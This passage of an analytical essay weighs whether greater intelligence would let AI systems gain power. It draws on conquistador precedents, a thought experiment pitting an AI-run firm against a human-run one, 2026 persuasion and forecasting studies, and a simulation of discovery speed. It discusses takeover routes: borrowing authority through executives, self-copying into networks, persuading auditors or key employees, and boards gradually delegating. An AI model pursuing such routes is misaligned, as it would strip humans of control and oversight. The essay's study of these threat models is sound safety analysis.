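The data are more useful for systems near the human range. We shouldn't expect an AI that reasons about as well as an excellent economist, and has no other advantage, to become powerful through its reasoning alone, since the economists in the table didn't. But the data can't set a limit on the power of a system far more intelligent than all of them, or rule out that it would gain power by means no person has tried.

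### Why groups are different

Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. He thinks this is because a person's intelligence also benefits other people. More intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and can organise complicated projects such as making semiconductors.

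Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. His invention gave him little power. But Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks this helped it build a global empire.

The difference between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. Individual incomes depend heavily on luck, such as who happens to get a good job or fall ill. Averaging over millions of people cancels out most of this luck, so national averages can be strongly correlated even if nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else. To show wider benefits, researchers would have to find that an extra point of average IQ raises a nation's average income by more than an extra point raises an individual's. Cause and effect also run both ways, since richer countries have better schools and healthier children, and both raise test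 scores.

Patel's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on those comparisons, because Henrich's evidence about the collective brain is a separate reason to think that groups can do what no clever individual can. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* also distinguishes the power of a species from that of an individual. Humanity's power over nature has produced a world of markets and governments, and an individual gains power mostly by doing well within them. The inventor of a steam engine, for example, adds to humanity's power, but someone else may own the factory that uses it.

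Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everybody else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This argument makes a single brilliant AI seem less dangerous, but it doesn't show that humans would keep control. Customers and investors could move to automated firms one sensible decision at a time, and people could gradually lose their economic influence, as in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

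### How a few hundred Spaniards conquered two empires

Most mayors and chief executives get their authority from institutions that already exist. Conquerors are a harder case for Patel's view, because they have to gain authority over people who have never accepted it.

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. His expedition was illegal, and he destroyed his ships so that the men couldn't retreat. A little over two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its emperor and gave orders through him.

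The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests in a 2020 essay as precedents for an AI takeover. He argues that a small force with only moderate advantages has sometimes taken over a large region quickly, even though it knew little about the place and its own leaders were fighting each other. If so, an AI might not need overwhelming technology either, though he doesn't claim that the conquests prove anything about AI.

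We have no good reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered, and Pizarro couldn't read. The conquests are therefore a test of whether a small group can become powerful without starting out stronger than its opponents, not of whether intelligence brings power. The answer depends on what advantages the Spaniards did have.

**Allies.** Cortés had far more than 500 men when he defeated the Aztecs. On his way inland he fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo estimates that by the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards were therefore about 1% of their own side or less. The Aztecs had perhaps 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so the two armies were not obviously unequal, and the puzzle is how a small group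 of foreigners came to lead one of them. Pizarro also found allies, including some Inca generals who helped him take the city of Cuzco.

**Weapons.** Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to both empires. But the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Aztec warriors killed many Spaniards, and the expedition came close to destruction several times. Kokotajlo concludes that the advantage was important but not huge. He probably underrates it in the Americas, because neither empire had iron weapons or cavalry, and their soldiers, who had never seen a horse, couldn't quickly learn how to stop one.

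**Disease.** When Pizarro arrived, the Incas were suffering a devastating plague and a civil war. In Mexico, smallpox apparently came with a second Spanish force and spread after the Spaniards had killed the emperor and fled Tenochtitlan. It struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo therefore thinks it had fairly little effect on who won the battle for the city, but suggests it may have helped the Spaniards betray and dominate their allies afterwards.

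Kokotajlo's own main addition is **experience**, which he calls a non-expert guess. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country much better than the Spanish did. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned through practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, who had also ruled through a captive emperor. The Incas, by contrast, let Pizarro approach because he said he came in peace.

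### Historians' objections

The usual objection is that Kokotajlo gives disease too small a part. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which a reader raised in reply to him, emphasises that people in the Americas had no previous exposure to the diseases Europeans brought. A defender of Kokotajlo can answer that if an epidemic kills nine people in ten, an empire that outnumbered its invaders by 10,000 to one still outnumbers them by 1,000 to one. But power doesn't shrink in proportion to population. An army may be unable to use its remaining soldiers if its commanders are dead and farmers can't bring in the harvest. In Peru especially, plague and civil war came before Pizarro, so it is hard to say how he would have done against a healthy and united empire.

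Kokotajlo's best reply is the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, a conqueror who had no help from disease. Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men, and several of his opponents had more cannons. But he had better ships and more support from home than the Spaniards had, and he wanted to hold ports rather than rule whole empires. His success is evidence that a small force can gain control of important places, but weaker evidence that one can take over everything.

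Historians also object to treating the native peoples as one side. A reader cites *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, in the discussion after a talk by Kokotajlo in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Mexico contained many peoples who were looking for allies against each other, especially against whoever was strongest. They used the Spaniards for their own ends as much as the Spaniards used them.

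The conquest also took far longer than two years if it includes establishing more direct control. At first the Spaniards couldn't speak the local languages, and they left most existing rulers in place and collected tribute through them. Still, ruling through local institutions was enough for them to become dominant and extract enormous wealth from the Americas within a generation.

The way Kokotajlo chose his three cases is also a problem. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar case from the same period, and found Afonso after a short search. That is better than choosing three famous winners, but he was looking for a success rather than counting attempts. Asked about failures, he said that perhaps six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and that this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. He argues that no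 other empires as large existed there for anyone to fail to conquer. Even so, we can't work out the next small force's odds from three successes.

### What the conquests suggest about AI

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. A would-be ruler wins a small victory, gains allies and uses them to win a larger one. People join because they expect others to join, so the ruler never has to be stronger than everyone at once. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could similarly be a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by then the advisers are effectively in charge.

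The objection about native rivalries makes this version more plausible. If the peoples of Mexico brought the Spaniards into their wars because they worried more about their rivals than about the Spaniards, competing companies or governments might bring in AI systems for the same reason. The precedent would then support a warning about division among humans at least as much as one about intelligent AI.

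The argument is weaker when it treats intelligence as a substitute for experience. Kokotajlo admits that an AI presumably wouldn't have experience of taking over the world, but thinks that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits. The conquests can't support this, because on his own account the Spaniards won partly through practice. Burke and Wills were intelligent but starved because they lacked local knowledge. But Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed and learned about its politics as he went, and an AI could start with detailed histories of Cortés. The people it faced would have read those histories too, and people have been discussing machines that escape their control since the 1960s, whereas the Incas had no warning of what Pizarro intended.

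### Thousands of copies, and the authority they would need

One reader of Patel's essay argues in a reply that, in distinguishing individuals from groups, Patel wrongly counts AI as an individual. Thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals, the reader says, could act together as a group, perhaps in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice.

The same reader thinks power among humans goes to whoever can direct other people, because human abilities are spread across many people. One person understands physics, another can win a crowd's loyalty, and somebody has to bring them together. An AI could have both abilities. It would need fewer outsiders than Trevithick did, and its copies wouldn't have to spend years learning to trust each other.

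This is a good reply to the claim that no single mind can do what a society does, but it doesn't address Patel's point about authority. Britain's engineers worked in a country with courts, banks and a navy, and thousands of copies of an AI would not have any of these just because they agreed with each other. Shared goals would let the copies cooperate, but they would still need people outside the group to obey them, sell to them or leave them alone.

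But authority isn't fixed, and there are several ways to get it. Swedish parties appear to promote people who show ability, and an organisation might likewise let an AI make more decisions after it had made good ones. An AI that controlled some money could pay people to act for it, although Grace notes that this depends on whether its owners let it keep any. It could also borrow authority by advising someone who already has it. Cortés and Pizarro borrowed authority by force when they ruled through captive emperors, and Kokotajlo suggests that they got their first respectful hearings partly because they claimed to speak for a powerful state.

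Authority exercised through someone else is easy to lose. The people of Tenochtitlan rebelled while Cortés held their emperor, and his men had to fight their way out of the city at night with heavy losses. He recovered because the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, took him in. An AI that gave orders through a company's chief executive could lose its position just as suddenly if the executive stopped listening. Whether it could recover would depend on who else would help it and whether anybody had switched it off.

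## A company run by AI against a company run by a human with AI help

An AI adviser can borrow the authority of the person it advises, but that person also benefits from the AI's intelligence. In a 2022 thought experiment, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. In the other, an AI does every job, including chief executive.

Barak and Edelman expect AI to overtake people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science over the next few decades. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI that can make plans that take years to carry out. They still doubt that a company run by AI would have much of an advantage over one run by a human with AI help.

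The comparison between the two firms is meant to show that an AI that wanted control would have to beat people using powerful AI tools, which is harder than being more intelligent than a person. People will have those tools by the time anyone has built a superintelligence. A common picture of AI takeover leaves the tools out and assumes that people would face the superintelligence with only their own brains.

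### Why strategy might not reward extra intelligence

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how soon anyone can tell whether the work was good. Writing a program, designing a bridge and choosing shares for the best return next week are short-term goals, because someone can soon test the result. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Taking over the world would also be a long-term goal, and might involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

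They argue that humans would lose control only if, in several important fields, AI systems with long-term goals were far more useful than systems without them. Otherwise a company or country could use only systems with short-term goals and give up very little.

They have two main reasons to doubt this. One is that AI systems have trouble learning by trial and error when rewards come only after many steps. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance that an attempt reaches the reward is (1 − p)^H. If p is 1%, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000, so the system almost never finds out what works. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't relaunch a failed product in last year's market. The formula overstates the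 difficulty where a trainer can reward progress along the way or where mistakes are easy to repair. Running a company offers some of both, though quarterly profits can be a poor guide to how a ten-year plan is going.

The other reason is that the world becomes hard to predict. Elaborate computer models of the weather beat simple rules by a wide margin for days or weeks, but further ahead the advantage shrinks. Barak and Edelman think economies behave similarly. They cite Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters and advises skipping both questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nothing can answer, because effort is more useful on the questions in between. If economies do behave this way, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns for most of a chief executive's longest-term plans. Barak and Edelman take the moderate test scores of Swedish leaders as support for this.

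An AI adviser could still be very useful. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human boss could understand the reason and check whether the share rose. Putting an AI in charge would improve on this only if it had good strategies that couldn't be justified by a measure like market share. Barak and Edelman compare these strategies to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which may have no explanation except an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. A board of directors would have to follow such a strategy on trust for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would do this, or that the real world often rewards strategies of this kind.

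### Replies from readers

One reader of Barak and Edelman objects to the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather. Weather drifts back towards the seasonal average, so today's information eventually becomes useless, but wealth and technology can keep growing. After thirty years, a firm that earns 12% a year will have about 1.7 times as much as one that earns 10%, without needing to predict anything about year thirty. Barak answers that a simple rule can capture the long-run trend, and that what remains is mostly noise. That is a good answer about predicting growth, but people can know that companies tend to grow without knowing how to make one grow faster.

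Another reader restates the argument as saying that humans are already close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy, so even a computer the size of Jupiter couldn't run a company much better. The reader admits that Barak and Edelman may have meant something weaker. But their argument needs a claim like this, and human success at running companies doesn't show how close people are to the limit.

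The most damaging reply to Barak and Edelman is that a superintelligence would not rely on long plans if, as they argue, such plans bring little benefit. It could instead take short steps where it had a clear advantage, such as breaking into computer networks and installing itself on as many machines as possible. Barak and Edelman expect AI tools to help defenders too, perhaps by letting people build far more software that they can prove secure. The outcome would then depend on whose tools were better and whether the defenders' tools did what the defenders wanted. Another reader points out that people often struggle to get a chatbot to do what they mean, while an AI with the same abilities built in might not have that problem.

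Barak and Edelman's distinction between the two kinds of job is also less clear than it looks. A commenter gives the example of Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. It wasn't obvious that his outline would be useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. Many executives also care mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

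### Capability, power and two predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also expect people with AI to keep outperforming AI alone. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to spread. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* holds that power matters much more for risk than intelligence does. According to a summary of the paper, it regards modern humans as already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, because of accumulated tools and knowledge. On this view, AI is one more tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI.

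On this view, a more capable system does not automatically become more powerful. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram from the essay in which people who fear superintelligence treat capability as leading more or less inevitably to power. Narayanan and Kapoor put institutions, incentives and regulation between the two. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argues that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices. For instance, a system that can design a drug still needs somebody to give it a laboratory.

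Their argument is easier to test because they also name two areas where they think AI has little room to beat people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". A reader quotes the passage on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay.

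The reader argues that predicting people who keep adapting is like the halting problem, which no general computer program can solve. But that would limit human forecasters and persuaders just as much, so it can't show that they will keep up with AI.

The predictions matter because a system that was not much better than trained humans at persuading people or foreseeing events would have trouble gaining allies or outmanoeuvring its opponents. Results from 2026 provide evidence on both predictions.

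### Debate champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers measured persuasion by how much further agreement moved than in the control group.

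The human side had skilled people and good conditions. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid to prepare, with prizes of up to £1,000. Another group came from roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people.

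| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 debaters came back for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

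The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and started arriving in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so it probably wasn't more persuasive word for word. Speed seems to have mattered a great deal here, although Narayanan and Kapoor, according to the summary of their essay, say it rarely matters outside games and other constrained settings.

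Another experiment, using real money, compared the AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations to Save the Children.

None of this directly refutes the prediction about persuasion. Someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't acted against their own interest, and people who give to charity usually approve of the cause. The study does undermine the prediction's underlying idea, at least for text conversations, because it turned out to be possible to be much more persuasive than trained people are. It also counts against Barak and Edelman, who doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation because even a clever adult struggles to get a bone from a dog. One of their readers had already replied that a person is better at this than another dog would be.

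Better persuasion would give an AI some power, but less than readers might infer from the table. The researchers decided which side the AI argued for and provided it with people who had agreed to talk. An AI acting for itself would have to find its own audience, and rival campaigns could use equally persuasive systems to argue the opposite. Professional canvassers may also do much better face to face than they did by typing.

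But an AI looking for allies might need to persuade only one employee with the right password, or a few investors, rather than the average voter. The study doesn't measure success at persuading people to do something risky or disloyal, the kind of persuasion that would matter most in a takeover.

### Forecasting tournaments

The evidence on forecasting changed within a year. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark comparing AI systems with people in February 2026, its professional forecasters were still ahead. Metaculus projected that AI might overtake its wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

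In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, found that AI systems could probably forecast as well as skilled humans. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth.

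The leading forecasting systems are mostly ordinary language models inside a program that organises their research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes trying one made by the startup FutureSearch. When asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the system started three helper programs, read 16 websites within two minutes, and gave a 7% chance after five minutes. It gave sensible reasons, such as the hundreds of viruses that cause colds, but nobody can check the forecast until 2040.

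Here too, the advantage comes largely from doing more work. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, estimates that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks AI still has worse judgment than people about how things tend to go, and is sometimes overconfident in its reasoning. But he now thinks judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when they don't have time for proper analysis.

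Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction therefore looks doubtful, though it hasn't clearly failed. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, treats both of their predictions as false or soon to be. But AI has only reached parity on ForecastBench, and one Cup is a small sample. The forecaster at Telling the Future compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict contests. The prediction was also strongest for teams of people with tools, and the Cup didn't test AI against such a team. However, top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the humans in these contests had AI help. If AI systems keep winning for several more seasons, the prediction will be hard to defend.

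This evidence weakens Barak and Edelman's argument less, because that argument was about distant events. But how far ahead people can predict depends partly on who is predicting. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the small group of people with the best records. At 300 days ahead, they could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Nobody knows whether AI can predict much further ahead than that, and 300 days is far short of a ten-year business plan.

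Developers can also get round part of the training problem by giving a system only the information available at some past date, asking it to predict what happened next and correcting its mistakes. A human forecaster who knows the result can't forget it and try again. Training this way is like returning to an earlier position in chess, except that historical records include only the move somebody made. They can show that sales rose after a company cut its prices, but not what would have happened without the cut.

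### From a good forecast to a good decision

A chief executive most needs that missing information. A forecast that the economy will shrink is useful, but the executive also has to know what will happen if the firm closes a factory and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who talked to the writer thought AI had improved but was probably still behind the best human forecasters.

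Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a system correctly predicts that firms that close factories usually go bankrupt soon afterwards. Those firms may close factories because they are already failing, in which case keeping the factories open wouldn't save them. To choose well, a chief executive has to know what the closure itself would cause.

Forecasting already makes money, and money is a form of power. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where Americans bet on events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so FutureSearch's gain of 6% since June on $100,000 is probably a better guide. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* names hedge funds as the quickest buyers, and says that another startup, Mantic, has worked for a large American company and the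 British government. In all these cases, the money or advice goes to people, who decide what to do with it. Once everyone trading in a market has a similar system, they will all find it much harder to profit.

### Running a business

No AI has run a large company for a decade, so the two kinds of firm have never really competed, but there have been much smaller trials. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took orders, but it sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and the shop lost money. Newer models have since replaced that one, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems could do. Still, an AI that customers can talk into bad deals would also have trouble negotiating with investors or rival firms.

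AI systems can now also finish much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated this length at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

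The length of tasks that AI can do is growing very fast, which weakens any argument that AI can do only brief jobs. But a task with a clear result that someone can check at the end is short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, however many hours it takes. An AI's performance in running a company for sixteen hours would be easy to measure, but it would show almost nothing about the company's strategy. The growth in task length is better evidence that the AI engineers in both firms will be excellent than that an AI should run a company.

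### When the human firm hands over its decisions

The thought experiment assumes that the human chief executive keeps making the decisions, but the firm might give this up without any contest. A reader of Barak and Edelman asks how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into an AI "with a human peripheral". If the adviser is right more often than the chief executive, the firm does slightly worse on average each time the chief executive overrules it, so the directors may prefer someone who overrules it less. Eventually the chief executive might only sign what the adviser recommends, even though nobody decided to put an AI in charge.

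In chess, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, according to a footnote by Barak and Edelman. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, appeared, and they presume the human would now be superfluous. This weakens the idea that people using AI must always be ahead of AI alone, since the human may add nothing except delay. Business is messier than chess, so humans may remain useful there for much longer.

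Narayanan himself seems to expect a lot of delegation to AI. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, he described in an interview a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. This fits his view that power depends on human and institutional choices, because people would be choosing to delegate, but it means those choices may not be much of a barrier to AI gaining power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* predicts that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will push organisations past the obstacles that would otherwise slow adoption.

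Another reader, however, thinks a firm led by a human would beat an equally capable firm run by AI, because investors, customers and regulators would trust the human-led firm more. That is a good reason to expect companies to keep human bosses, but a weaker reason to expect those bosses to make the decisions. A firm could get most of the benefit by having a person give the speeches and sign the contracts.

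Barak and Edelman's safeguard requires an adviser to explain how each decision would improve something the boss can measure. This would work well if the boss could judge the explanations, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades largely by supplying more information than a person can, and they warn that a misaligned system might use persuasion on the people who audit it. A boss who has ten minutes to read a long, fluent case for a merger may agree to it without checking much of it.

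A board that has let an AI run its firm for five years can still dismiss it and regain control if the staff remember how to run the firm or a different system can take over. The board loses that option if every available replacement has the same faults, or if the firm would fail before people could relearn the work. Competition may push the board towards losing it anyway, because keeping people trained for jobs that AI does better costs money that a rival could save by letting such staff go.

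## A simulated race to new technology: how far intelligence speeds up discovery

In many stories about AI takeover, a superintelligence invents something that nobody else has, such as tiny self-copying machines, and the people who own the armies and factories can't respond in time. To take over this way, an AI would have to discover things much faster than people do, but it wouldn't have to be better than them at running a company. Luuk has built a mathematical model to estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery.

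In his model, intelligence helps an agent choose which ideas to test but doesn't make the tests run faster. If each test means growing cells or building a prototype, even an agent that always chooses correctly has to wait for the results.

### What Archimedes was missing

Luuk supports the idea with a historical example. Archimedes calculated pi with remarkable precision, worked out the law of the lever and laid some of the foundations of calculus, so his mind was probably comparable to Einstein's. Luuk argues that Archimedes didn't discover relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, detailed observations of the planets, a developed calculus and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. On an imaginary scale from 0 (prehistoric knowledge) to 1,000 (relativity), Luuk places Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Nobody could cover 800 steps in one lifetime,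 and a superintelligence would face the same problem with whatever lies beyond today's knowledge.

This resembles Henrich's point about accumulated culture, but the things Archimedes lacked include both ideas and data. Algebra and calculus are products of thought, and somebody in ancient Syracuse could in principle have invented both without new instruments. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, another of Luuk's examples of what Archimedes failed to produce, also needs no experiments. A mind that ran a thousand times faster might have worked out this mathematics in a lifetime. But the planetary observations and the experiment on light required someone to build equipment and look. The example is therefore good evidence that missing data can stop a genius, but weaker evidence that missing ideas can stop a mind much faster than any human one.

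### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

The model is part of Luuk's chain of six conditions, which runs from the appearance of a superintelligent agent to the misuse of its capabilities. Three of the steps must be fast for a catastrophe to follow within minutes or, at most, a couple of weeks. The agent must quickly acquire any knowledge it lacks, quickly use its knowledge to gain enough access, such as control of a weapon or a power grid, and soon misuse the resulting capability.

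An AI could meet these conditions in three main ways. It could gain control of something dangerous that already exists, do everything through computers, or invent a new physical technology. Slow experiments block only the third. If published knowledge is already enough to cause a catastrophe, for example, the AI has nothing left to discover, so the speed of experiments doesn't matter. Luuk accepts this and relies on restricting access to block the other two routes.

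He also notes that a catastrophe could happen by accident or more slowly. An AI that took two years to develop a decisive technology would be too slow to meet his test for a fast catastrophe, but the result could still be disastrous.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Imagine a researcher with a long list of hypotheses. A share r of them are productive, meaning that testing them would lead to progress. With probability b, the researcher picks the best productive hypothesis on the list. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a random pick is productive with probability r. Luuk uses b, which runs from 0 to 1, as his measure of intelligence. The chance that the next test is productive is:

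p = b + (1 − b)r

If the list stays the same, it takes 1/p tests on average to get a productive one. Since every test takes equally long, we can find how much faster one agent is than another by dividing its p by the other's:

speed-up = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

Luuk calls an agent with a b of 0.9 "superintelligent" and one with 0.1 "regular". Suppose that 5% of the hypotheses are productive. The superintelligent agent's chance of picking a productive one is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the regular agent's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The superintelligent agent needs about 1.1 tests and the regular agent about 6.9, so the superintelligent agent is 6.2 times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, the chances are 0.95 and 0.55, and the speed-up is only 1.7, because even random picks often work. As productive hypotheses become very rare, random picks stop helping either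 agent, and the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, which is the upper limit however hard the problem is.

The algebra is right, but the ceiling of 9 comes from the regular agent's 0.1, which Luuk chose rather than measured. In the model, a regular researcher finds the best idea one time in ten, whether the list contains twenty ideas or twenty million. If real researchers find it only once in a thousand attempts on the hardest problems, the ceiling is 900. Luuk did try weaker agents, including one with a b of 0.009, which raises the ceiling to 100. We can use the formula to calculate how the speed-up depends on the gap between two agents, but we would still have to find out how large the gap is between people and a superintelligence.

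### Six races

Luuk simulated a whole research programme with 100 real hypotheses and, in most scenarios, several hundred useless ones. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and whether a hypothesis helps can depend on what the agent has already adopted. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, ten hypotheses that many others depend on need authorisation, so testing one of them takes 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one.

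Luuk ran every scenario 100 times at each level of intelligence. The table shows the average time an agent took to make all the progress open to it. In the first two scenarios the agent starts with 70% of the real hypotheses confirmed, and in the others it starts with 10%.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect chooser | Superintelligent agent's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
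| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Without authorisations, if a physical test takes a month, the regular agent needs just over seven years, the superintelligent agent about ten months and the perfect chooser nine months. Perfect choices save less than a month compared with very good ones, and intelligence beyond that could not save any more time.

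Most of the gap between 9.4 and 902 comes from Luuk's assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long, since the perfect chooser runs about nine tests in either setting. The first two rows are more informative. Adding useless hypotheses hardly slows the superintelligent agent, but the regular agent takes more than four times as long. Intelligence therefore brings a large advantage only when most ideas fail. Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects a sudden takeover through new physical technology, because the problems where intelligence helps most also require many slow tests.

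### What else a smarter agent could do

All of this assumes that intelligence is only skill at choosing from a list. Luuk acknowledges that keeping the test time fixed is his model's strongest assumption, and a smarter agent might well find ways to test faster.

One is to invent a better test. Luuk replies that a new instrument or method is itself a hypothesis, so somebody has to develop and check it at the old speed. But this has to be done only once. Suppose the perfect chooser spends 300 units developing a method that cuts each later test from 100 units to 10. A project that needs nine more tests then takes 390 units instead of 900, and one that needs 90 takes 1,200 instead of 9,000. Assuming a fixed test time therefore becomes more misleading as the research programme gets longer. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this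 out.

A smarter agent might also think of hypotheses that nobody had listed. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. It comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. For much of that time, they apparently lacked the idea rather than the evidence. In Luuk's simulation, confirming one hypothesis can open up others, but the set is fixed from the start, so no agent can find a shortcut that he didn't put there.

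Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that it did in a year what would have taken laboratory methods 80 years. But AlphaFold learned from structures that researchers had spent decades measuring, and it doesn't fully predict how a protein will behave in the body. Simulation works best where people have already done a lot of experiments, so it is less helpful to an AI trying to invent something unlike anything that exists.

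Reasoning can also replace some tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Einstein developed general relativity through mathematics, years of concentration and thought experiments, rather than by collecting large amounts of data. Luuk answers that a theory becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. That is a good reason for scientists to be cautious, but an agent can act on a theory before anyone has confirmed it. If the theory is right, the first machine built from it will work and will also serve as the experiment. Most new theories are wrong, though, and each failed machine uses up time and materials.

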